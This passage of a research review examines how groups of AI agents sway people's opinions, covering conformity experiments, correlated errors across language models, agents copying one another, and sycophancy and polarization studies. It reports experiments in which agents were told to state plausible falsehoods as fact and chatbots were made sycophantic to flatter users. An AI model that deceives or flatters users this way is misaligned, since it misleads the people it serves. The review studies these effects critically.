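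Age may explain part of that finding. People in the five-agent group were 31.9 years old on average, while the other two groups averaged over 38. Within the five-agent group, younger people reported more pressure on the topic of self-driving cars, by about 0.035 points per year of age. If the same slope holds across groups, a seven-year difference would account for roughly 0.24 points, or a third of the gap between one agent and five on that topic. But age can't explain why five agents failed to persuade. Younger people in the three-agent group tended to change their opinions more, so a younger group should have been easier to persuade.

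The number of statistical tests is another concern. Song and colleagues analysed each outcome four times, once for each of the two topics, once for agreeing agents and once for disagreeing agents. This makes eight tests for opinion change and extremity alone. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in twenty comes out significant when there is no real effect. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00625. The two significant results for opinion change have p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03, and the result for extremity is about 0.007, so none would pass. The correction is stricter than necessary because the tests overlap, with each conversation counted once under its topic and once under the agents' stance. Still, these results need replication before anyone treats them as settled.

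The larger groups differed from the single agent in more than number. A participant in the three-agent group recalled the host saying something like "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree", and another said the host had emphasised that they agreed. With only one agent, the host had no agreement to announce. The agents in the larger groups also praised one another's points, because Song and colleagues wanted them to come across as a group. The experiment therefore tested a cohesive group whose unanimity the host pointed out. An app in which five characters happen to share an opinion might have less effect.

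The experiment had no human group for comparison, so it cannot support Song and colleagues' conclusion that agents' influence is similar to that of human groups.

### Agents that are unanimous, divided or changing sides

All the agents in that experiment held the same opinion. In Asch's experiments, a single ally made a large difference. Lee and Lee tested whether the same is true of agents by putting each of their 127 participants in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents.

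Participants first marked their opinion of a statement on a slider from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support) and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The software then gave each agent a side based on that opinion. For 41 participants, all three agents took the opposing side throughout. For another 43, one agent opposed them and two supported them. The remaining 43 started the same way, but one supporting agent switched sides in the third round of conversation and the other in the fourth. Everyone marked their opinion and confidence again after each of the four rounds.

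Each person discussed one question of value and one of fact. The value questions included whether customers must always leave a tip in restaurants. Half of the factual statements were true and half were false, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". An agent that had to oppose a true statement was instructed to present a plausible falsehood as fact. For example, it might claim that Cleopatra lived closer in time to the building of the pyramids than to the Moon landing.

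Lee and Lee used two measures of how far people had moved from their starting point. The absolute shift ignores direction, so a person who goes from +20 to +50 and one who goes from +20 to −10 both score 30. The signed shift includes direction. The table below gives the results after the last round, with positive net movement meaning movement towards the side opposed to the participant's original view.

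| Question | Agents | Absolute shift | Net movement towards the opposing side | Changed sides at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | All three oppose | 39.5 | 16.2 | 46.3% |
| Fact | One dissenter | 28.5 | 13.7 | 25.6% |
| Fact | Dissent spreads | 24.2 | 8.4 | 37.2% |
| Value | All three oppose | 15.7 | 5.2 | 12.2% |
| Value | One dissenter | 15.4 | −2.2 | 9.3% |
| Value | Dissent spreads | 15.5 | −2.1 | 9.3% |

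On factual questions, unanimous agents produced the largest absolute shifts. After every round, these shifts were reliably larger than those when dissent spread among the agents, and after the last two rounds they were also larger than those with a lone dissenter. On value questions, the absolute shifts were almost identical in all three conditions.

The other two columns, the signed shifts and the share of people who changed sides, did not differ reliably between the conditions for either kind of question. Unanimous agents made people revise their factual answers more, but some of those revisions moved away from the agents' position. Going by the averages, about 28 of the 39.5 points people moved were towards the agents and about 12 were away from them. With a lone dissenter, the figures were about 21 and 7. So unanimity went along with more movement in both directions, and Lee and Lee cannot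 say with confidence that it won more people over.

The design also leaves the cause of the larger shifts uncertain. Participants with unanimous agents heard opposing arguments from all three, while those with a lone dissenter heard them from only one. They may have responded to the extra arguments, the extra opponents or both. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the arguments the same. Lee and Lee also had no condition in which people reconsidered the question without agents, and they acknowledge that fatigue or growing familiarity with the task may have shifted answers.

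When dissent spread among the agents, the clearest effect was on people's confidence. By the end of the factual task, confidence had risen by 28.0 points among people who watched the other agents join the dissenter and by 14.2 points among people whose dissenter remained alone. It rose by 22.4 points among people who faced unanimous opposition, which did not differ reliably from either of the other groups. One participant said that when others started joining the minority, "I felt I must have missed something." The software had scheduled these changes of side in advance, although an agent that changes sides can look as if it has thought carefully.

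### What participants made of the group

Lee and Lee asked participants whether they had merely gone along with the agents (compliance) or had really changed their minds (conversion). Ratings averaged 2.20 for compliance and 4.62 for conversion, and hardly varied with the arrangement of the agents. These self-reports may be accurate, but it is also more flattering to say that you were persuaded than that you gave in. The experiment ended within half an hour, so it could not test whether the new opinions lasted.

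Participants rated the agents higher when two agreed with them and one dissented than when all the agents disagreed with them. On factual questions, for instance, trust averaged 4.79 in the first case and 3.53 in the second, on a 7-point scale. Lee and Lee interpret this partly as credit for the dissenter. However, the average includes the two agents that took the participant's side, and they were rated slightly higher than the dissenter. A simpler explanation is that people trust a group more when most of it agrees with them.

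*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, looks more closely at participants' written comments and describes three ways they responded. Some moved towards the agents' position, often because they had been unsure and the agents offered information that seemed credible. Some checked the agents' claims and became more convinced of their original opinion. Others went back and forth, accepting what the agents said but doubting the process that had produced it.

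When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often concluded that the pressure was coordinated and held more firmly to their own views. Some dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously because it seemed more independent. This is more direct evidence of reactance than Song and colleagues have, and it comes from groups of only three agents. However, it relies on participants explaining their own behaviour afterwards, and it does not show how often resistance outweighed persuasion.

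### Paintings and a simulated social network

*The More, the Stronger?* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports one other experiment, in which people discussed two paintings with either one agent or five. Here, opinions did shift significantly more with five agents, and they shifted towards the view that the agents expressed.

The difference from the experiment on social issues may be due to the subject. Many people have no firm opinion of a painting they have just seen, so five agents that disagree with them threaten little that they care about. Many more have already made up their minds about self-driving cars or video games. The paintings study lists users' existing beliefs among the factors that may change the effect, along with how artificial the agents' comments seem and whether the agents share the user's tastes. Because the study had no group of three, it cannot show whether influence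 kept growing up to five agents or levelled off earlier. There may be no general answer to how many agents are most persuasive.

People can also meet agents in larger networks, where they see posts and replies instead of joining one small conversation. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* describes a user study in which 122 people interacted with agents on a simulated platform. Polarized discussions seemed more emotional to them, made group identity more prominent, and contained less expressed uncertainty. These results describe how people experienced the discussions, so they don't show whether the agents changed anyone's opinion. They suggest that agents can make people more aware of belonging to a side, which is a condition for normative influence.

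### Why the results on value questions differ

Song and colleagues found that three disagreeing agents moved people's opinions on social issues more than one did. Lee and Lee found no effect of unanimity on questions of value. The contrast is sharper because, when only one agent disagreed with a participant in Lee and Lee's experiment, two others agreed with them. Asch's results suggest that such support should help people keep their opinions, which should have increased the difference between facing one dissenter and facing unanimous opponents.

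There is some sign that support mattered. On value questions, 41.9 percent of the people who began with two supporters shifted only toward a stronger form of their original opinion over the four rounds, compared with 17.1 percent of those whom all three agents opposed. Lee and Lee do not report a statistical test of this difference, and it does not show clearly in the average shifts.

One likely reason for the conflict is that Song and colleagues' topics were partly questions of fact. Whether violent video games contribute to violence among young people is largely a factual matter, even if few participants could have cited the research, and on that topic three agents had more influence than one. Whether to allow self-driving cars is more of a value judgment, and there the number of agents made no difference. The two experiments are therefore consistent with the idea that people pay more attention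 to a group of agents when they think the question has a right answer. Two topics are too few to confirm this, and they differed in many other ways, including how much experience people had of each.

The agents also argued differently. Song and colleagues' agents gave practical reasons, such as the risk that self-driving cars could fail or collect private data. For value questions, Lee and Lee instructed their agents to appeal to social approval, shared values and possible damage to one's reputation. Someone who dislikes tipping may not care that three agents warn of other people's disapproval. If those arguments were weak, having more agents repeat them would have had little effect, and the lack of opinion change would be due more to the arguments than to the questions being about values.

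Differences in procedure and in participants' age could also have contributed. Lee and Lee's experiment had no host to announce who agreed with whom. Participants marked their opinion on a slider five times, and each answer may have made them more reluctant to change it. The participants were also older on average, and in Song and colleagues' three-agent group, older people tended to change their opinions less.

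The two studies may not conflict. Lee and Lee's clearest results are for the absolute shift, but Song and colleagues measured movement towards the agents, so Lee and Lee's signed shift is the fairer comparison. On value questions, people facing unanimous agents ended up 7.4 points closer to the opposing side than people facing a lone dissenter, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of about -4 to 18 points. Song and colleagues found a gap of 0.67 points, about 13 percent of their scale, which would be about 13 points on Lee and Lee's. That falls within the interval, so Lee and Lee's data cannot rule out an effect on value questions as large as the one Song and colleagues found.

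## When agreement among agents is evidence and when it is repetition

Someone who changes an answer because five agents disagree with it may be giving in to pressure, but may also be reasoning well. Agreement among advisers can be strong evidence. Its strength depends on how often each adviser is right and whether they tend to be wrong about the same things.

### Three advisers, five advisers and five copies

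Suppose a question has two possible answers and a user has no idea which is right, so the odds are even. An adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks one of them. This multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, which makes it 70 percent likely to be right. If a second adviser's errors are unrelated to the first's, their agreement multiplies the odds by 2.33 again. In general, when n independent advisers agree and each is right with probability p, the probability that they are right is

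P = pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)

If each adviser independently has a probability p = 0.7 of being right on a yes-or-no question, three who agree are right with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 percent. Five who agree are right about 99 percent of the time.

Now suppose the five advisers are copies of one program and always give the same answer. The first copy's answer raises the probability to 70 percent. The other four answers leave it there, because those copies would have repeated the first answer whether it was right or wrong.

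Agreement among agents is no evidence at all when a developer has chosen their position. An agent given a persona that opposes self-driving cars will oppose them whatever the facts are, so hearing from five such agents leaves the probability at 50 percent, where it started. Song and colleagues and Lee and Lee assigned the agents their sides in their experiments. The agents' arguments may still have been good, but the number of agents making them didn't make their conclusion more likely to be true.

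Most real panels lie somewhere between copies and independent advisers. A correlation r describes how far their errors overlap. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the advisers are always right or wrong together. The effective number of opinions is then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula is based on how much the share of correct advisers varies from question to question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that share as p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent advisers that would produce the same variance. For five advisers with r = 0.8, it is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more advisers hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25.

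The probability that a unanimous panel is right depends on the pattern of the errors as well as on the effective number. For example, if five advisers all repeat a single answer 80 percent of the time and answer independently otherwise, their correlation is 0.8. When they agree, they are right about 71 percent of the time, barely better than one adviser.

### How far different models share their errors

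Building each agent on a different language model does less to make their opinions independent than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

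Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number of independent opinions in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective number was about 2.2. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

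Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7. Groups of human annotators had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions, roughly twice the models'.

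Newer and more accurate models still seem to make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two AI-written responses was better. Each model was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent opinions. All three were wrong at once 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

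Adding three models from Google and five weaker ones to these three raised the effective number to 3.8, but a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the original three. A panel needs members who are good at the task as well as independent.

Models can make the same errors because some wrong answers are plausible. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. Models can also share errors because they read the same material. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models had to establish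 how real events had turned out, and their errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. The paper attributes the shared failures mostly to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence.

A user who asks several different models therefore gets more information than one who asks the same model several times, but often not much more. The figures depend on the task. All of these tasks had a fixed set of answers, so the results are weaker evidence about open-ended advice, where models have more ways to differ.

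### Agents that follow one another

These measurements come from models that answered separately. In a group chat, every agent after the first has usually read other agents' answers before it writes its own. If agents tend to adopt the answers they read, their answers become less independent, even when the agents run on different models.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this loss in groups of three agents, each group made up of copies of one small model. The agents answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own. In a comparison condition, they reconsidered just as many times but saw only their own earlier answers. On questions where the agents had at first disagreed, the three were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent opinions after twelve rounds of discussion, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without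 contact.

Discussion made the groups look much more certain but little more accurate. After three rounds, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the agents had no contact, while accuracy was at most about one point higher than in a simple vote on their first answers. When three agents started out split two to one and ended up unanimous, they usually settled on the majority's answer, right or wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for rough numerical estimates. The agents' estimates converged as they talked, but combining five agents and letting them debate reduced the error by only 2.1 percent compared with a single agent.

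*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that even in panels that combine several model families, debate often made members' answers more correlated than when they answered separately. The effect was larger for trivia than for mathematics.

More capable models also follow a reported majority, at least when its answer is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sentences with a missing word. They asked each question 100 times without showing other answers and 100 times with a list of invented participants who had all chosen the same word. With ten participants listed, models chose that word 49 percentage points more often if they sometimes gave it without the list, and 30 points more often if they had never given it but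 it was close in meaning to their most common answer. If it was far in meaning from their most common answer, the list had almost no effect. Listing ten participants instead of five made little difference.

A model's tendency to go along with a majority also depends on which group the majority supposedly belongs to. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 openly available models a unanimous wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time when the participants had no label, 16.7 percent when they were labelled as members of the model's own group and 7.6 percent when they were labelled as members of another. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate for unlabelled participants. An ally who gave the right answer made no difference if it came from the same group as the majority, although a single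 ally had greatly helped Asch's human subjects resist the majority.

Whether models conform to a majority evidently depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models given a version of Asch's task almost never adopted the majority's wrong answer, and one began to do so only when the prompt named the experiment. A model's training data may have included Asch's experiment, so the model could be reproducing the known result. By contrast, Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes an experiment by Alessandro Bellina and colleagues in which models that judged lines perfectly on their own started giving wrong answers after being told that a group had chosen them.

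Most of these tasks had right answers, but agents also converge on matters of opinion. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 2,500 debates on contentious topics and found that agents told to start out neutral tended to join the larger side or the side with the more capable model. A user who joins such a debate late may see a consensus that formed in large part because one side started with more agents.

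### People with one, three or five AI advisers

The most direct evidence on how people judge the worth of agreement comes from Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. Each of its 348 participants made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether a person in a 1990s American census earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

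Participants read a profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence, then saw the advice and made a final prediction. For 260 participants, the researchers varied the number of AI advisers between one, three and five. The other 88 got advice from the more human-like panels of three.

The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction by checking a series of facts about the profile, such as whether the person is married. Each tree was right on exactly 70 percent of the 50 cases. GPT-4o turned the factors behind each prediction into a short written explanation. Participants could not talk to the advisers, and the advisers had no access to one another's answers.

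Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64 percent of the time on average. In two of the three tasks, their final predictions were more accurate with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7 percent with three advisers and 70.6 percent with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68 percent with three and 64 percent with one. The number of advisers made no reliable difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not reliably better than one in any task, though the difference on dating was close to significant (p = 0.064).

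The trees' shared errors may be part of the reason. Three independent advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, would all agree on 37 percent of two-way questions. A rough calculation from Tsuchiya and Baba's averages suggests that their panels of three agreed on 54 to 67 percent, depending on the task. That would mean an error correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5, which would make three advisers equivalent to only 1.5 to 2 independent ones. Such a correlation is to be expected, because the researchers trained all the trees for a task on the same 500 cases.

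Participants relied on the panels much more when all three advisers agreed. The table shows what happened when a participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

| Task | Kept a right answer when all three were wrong | Kept a right answer when a split panel's majority was wrong | Switched to the right answer when all three gave it | Switched to the right answer when a split panel's majority gave it |
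|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When all three agents on a panel gave the same wrong advice, people who had started with the right answer gave it up in most cases, which researchers call over-reliance. But unanimity also made people much more willing to correct their own mistakes. Unless people can tell when the panel is wrong, unanimity will have both effects.

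With five advisers, the degree of agreement also affected how often participants changed their answers. In the reoffending task, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67 percent of the time when all five advisers agreed, 38 percent when one dissented and 21 percent when the panel split three to two. The dating task showed a similar decline. In the income task, a lone dissenter made no reliable difference, but a three-to-two split cut switching from 88 to 30 percent. These close splits did not improve accuracy in any task, and participants' comments suggest that disagreement sometimes confused them. This may also help explain why five advisers were no better than one.

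In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, whether the three trees agreed depended on the case and was not randomly assigned. Cases on which they agree probably differ from cases on which they disagree. When all three are wrong, for example, the profile may be misleading, such as that of a highly educated manager with a low income. Someone who answered such a case correctly may have been guessing, and so may have given up the answer more easily. Differences between the cases, rather than the agreement itself, could therefore explain part of the gap between 21 and 60 percent.

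A later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. In it, 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an AI system's overall verdict, and half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement was not evidence that the system was right.

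People still treated agreement as a sign that the advice was right. Seeing the separate verdicts raised the share of right advice they followed from 69.8 to 74.7 percent, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. The change came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed, and seeing them disagree made no difference. This is good evidence that visible agreement itself increases reliance. The participants' response was reasonable, because agreement is usually at least a little informative and they could not know that the researchers had made it uninformative.

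### Conforming or reasoning

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that their participants partly counted votes and partly conformed. They argue, among other things, that accuracy would have kept rising with panel size if people had only counted votes. But this is weak evidence of conformity, since even a perfect vote counter gains little from extra advisers who share the same errors.

The paper also reports that, in some conditions, participants who felt more pressure or thought the AI was more intelligent followed the majority more often. But only three of the 18 correlations tested in the comparison of panel sizes were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. One of the three involved pressure, while the other two linked reliance to the AI's perceived intelligence, which suggests that people followed the panel because they thought it knew better.

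Participants' ratings of pressure also suggest that normative influence was small. The average ratings ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 and did not reliably rise with the number of advisers. A few participants did write that they felt obliged to go along with a majority, while another described changing an answer on the principle of majority voting. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, agreement swayed people even though it was between two parts of one system, so there was no group of characters whose approval they might have wanted. Most of the influence in both experiments was probably informational.

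Informational influence can be rational. Suppose someone who is right 64 percent of the time disagrees with three advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If everyone's errors are independent, the panel is right in about 88 percent of such disagreements. If the advisers are copies of one another, it is right in about 57 percent. The person does better by switching in both cases, even though always doing so means giving up every right answer that the panel disputes. A low rate of keeping right answers therefore doesn't prove bad judgment.

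People can easily misjudge how much better the panel is. In the income task, participants who disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched 84 percent of the time, yet their accuracy on unanimous cases did not reliably improve. They must have exchanged right answers for wrong ones nearly as often as the reverse. Their average confidence on those cases also rose, from 3.90 to 4.41 on the scale from 0 to 6. But in the reoffending and dating tasks, following unanimous panels made people more accurate.

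Tsuchiya and Baba present their results as a counterexample to Song and colleagues' finding of no sign that a larger group of agents had more informational influence. The tasks may again explain the difference. Three matching predictions of an income look like three measurements of the same thing, but it is much less clear what agreement on whether to allow self-driving cars would be evidence of.

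## Polarization of opinion

On questions of opinion such as gun control, which have no right answer to check against, the main worry is that AI will divide people. Researchers call this polarization, but they use the word for several different things, and an experiment that finds one of them may reveal little about the others.

### Extreme opinions, divided populations and dislike

Song and colleagues measured extremity, which is how far one person's opinion lies from neutral. Population polarization is the spread of a population's opinions into opposed camps. A simple measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance of opinions from their mean.

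Suppose four people rate a statement 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3.5 is neutral. Each then talks with a group of agents. The agents might echo each person's existing view, or might urge everyone to support the statement.

| | Ratings | Mean | Average extremity | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Agents echo each person | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 2 | 4.25 |
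| Agents all push the same way | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

Average extremity doubles in both cases, but only the echoing agents divide the group. The two measures are related as follows:

variance = average squared extremity − (mean − 3.5)²

The average squared extremity is 4.25 whether the agents echo people or all push them the same way. When the agents echo people, the mean opinion stays at the midpoint, 3.5, and the variance is also 4.25. When they all push the same way, the mean rises to 5.5, two points above the midpoint, so the variance is 4.25 − 2² = 0.25. A rise in extremity therefore doesn't show that a society is becoming divided, because its opinions may be becoming more uniform.

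Affective polarization is dislike of people on the other political side, regardless of how far apart the two sides' opinions are. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The score is their rating of their own party minus their rating of the other. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), the average score among 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans was 47.5 points before the experiment. The researchers also asked participants how far apart they believed the two parties were on an issue, because people may dislike their opponents for views that few opponents hold.

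### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

People who agree often become more extreme by talking to one another. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they tended to like, and Americans, whom they tended to dislike. Both attitudes were stronger afterward. Psychologists call this group polarization. A 1976 research review by David Myers and Helmut Lamm found the same pattern in many other settings, including jury decisions and choices about risk.

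The whole group shifts further in the direction it already favoured, rather than splitting into camps as the name might suggest. A population becomes more divided only if groups on opposite sides both shift this way, for example if the people at 2 and 3 talk only to each other and the people at 4 and 5 do the same.

One explanation is that group members hear new arguments. Suppose three people all know the same reason against a plan, and each knows two reasons for it that the others don't. Each of them leaves the discussion with six reasons for the plan and still only one against. The other explanation is social comparison. People want to hold the view their group values at least as strongly as the other members do, so they move further towards it when they discover how committed the others are. Daniel Isenberg concluded in a 1986 review that both processes contribute, and that arguments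 tend to have the larger effect.

A language model can list more reasons for an opinion than most people could, and many of them will be new to a user who already holds that opinion. But five agents running on the same model may give few reasons that one of them could not have given alone.

It is less clear that agents can prompt social comparison, because people have less reason to care how they compare with others they know are programs. The only hint that agents can do so is a weakly supported finding by Song and colleagues that five agreeing agents made opinions more extreme than three agents giving the same arguments did.

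### Chatbots that agree with their users

Much more research exists on sycophancy in single chatbots, which is their tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The main experiments on sycophancy and extreme attitudes are in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with one instructed to challenge them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. A second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

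*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small, but they come from a single brief chat. The researchers had expected the chatbot without special instructions to increase extremity, but it did not do so significantly.

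A sycophantic chatbot echoes its users, so if people on both sides of an issue use one, their opinions should move further apart, as in the second row of the table. Users may not notice this. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who choose their own agents may therefore choose ones that agree with them and believe they are getting a neutral view.

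In a third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated flattery from information by having some chatbots validate or challenge people with facts and others do so without facts. The extremity of people's opinions differed between the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots only when the chatbots provided facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the selection of facts made opinions more extreme. Studies of human groups also usually find that arguments matter more than social comparison. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ranked-choice voting, a policy that few people know well. Biased search results strongly affected attitudes towards it, while a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect.

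One-sided facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in the selection of evidence people see. The world generates data *d* with probability p(d | true process), but a sycophantic AI picks examples from p(d | h\*), where h\* is the user's own hypothesis.

For example, suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind some number sequences. The real rule is "any rising numbers", but the user suspects "even numbers rising by two", which allows only a tenth as many sequences. An agreeable assistant offers 8, 10, 12. If the user assumes the assistant picks at random from the sequences that fit the correct rule, this example is ten times as likely if the user's rule is correct, so the user should multiply the odds on that rule by ten. Three such examples would multiply the odds by a thousand, although they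 are no evidence of whether the rule is right, because the assistant chose them to fit it. Several agents that each offered a different supporting example would have the same effect faster.

### Searching with AI

People also select evidence themselves through the questions they ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 Americans researched a topic such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others asked a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of articles.

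The researchers scored each person's searches as the percentage that leaned towards their existing view minus the percentage that leaned against it. The average was 1.5 points with the search engine and 15 to 16 points with the chatbots. These scores may exaggerate the difference, because people type keywords into a search engine and full sentences into a chatbot, and a leaning is easier to recognise in a sentence. People who used the search engine were also selective about which articles they clicked on, choosing an average of 4.5 that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it.

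Neither chatbot changed people's attitudes to the topic. Afterwards, everyone read two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it. But on a five-point scale, chatbot users agreed with the supporting article about 1.8 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points for search engine users.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues added 148 people who used a chatbot biased either towards or against their view. With the agreeing chatbot, the score for one-sided searches rose to 43 points. Attitudes moved 0.27 points further in their original direction on a six-point scale, compared with no average movement with a neutral chatbot. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Users did not reliably see the agreeing chatbot as more biased than the neutral one. The opposing chatbot made people's essays somewhat more balanced but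 had little effect on their searches or attitudes.

### A sycophantic AI that brought choices together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that ordinary chatbots polarize people. In the study, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without AI, talked with a standard chatbot, or talked with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

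Polarization was measured as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and those who leaned the other. More extreme choices raise this measure only if they move the two groups further apart.

The standard chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63 percent more supporting arguments than opposing ones overall. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. It significantly reduced polarization in ten of the thirty tasks and increased it in one. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less but did not polarize choices compared with having no AI.

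Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 percent wrongly predicted that the AI would increase polarization in these tasks. The probable reason it did not is that even a biased adviser mentions things its user has not considered. In tasks with right answers, the standard chatbot made people more accurate, which fits that explanation.

Users also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. People may like some agreement but dislike too much, which would reconcile the two findings.

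Across the experiments, a chatbot without special instructions did not reliably push people to extremes. The results for deliberately sycophantic chatbots differed, perhaps because the experiments covered different subjects. Many people have long-held positions on gun control or abortion that they can recognise as part of their political identity, but few have a settled view on how to split an investment. Groups of agents that share a user's politics are closer to the conditions in which Rathje and colleagues found an effect.

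AI may bring people together by moving them all towards the same view. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the data editor of the Financial Times that AI tends to move users towards mainstream opinion and expert judgment. That would reduce polarization across the population, but it depends on people with different politics using similar models. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses a simulation to suggest that models could diverge politically if users on each side choose different ones and developers train them on their users' feedback.

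### Simulated societies of agents

Researchers can also simulate a society of agents and track how their opinions change. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, Ohagi (2024) had 100 agents discuss whether AI should have human rights. Each agent held a position from −2 (AI must have these rights) to 2 (it must not), and the positions were evenly spread at the start. In each of ten rounds, every agent read the opinions of five others and then updated its own.

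A parameter α controlled whom the agents heard from. An agent with a position sᵢ above zero selected another with position sⱼ according to the weight

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(sⱼ − sᵢ)))

With α = 1, an agent at 1 gives a weight of 0.73 to an agent at 2 and 0.05 to one at −2, so it is about 15 times as likely to hear from the more extreme agent on its own side as from the one on the opposite side. With α = 0.5, the ratio falls to about 3.4.

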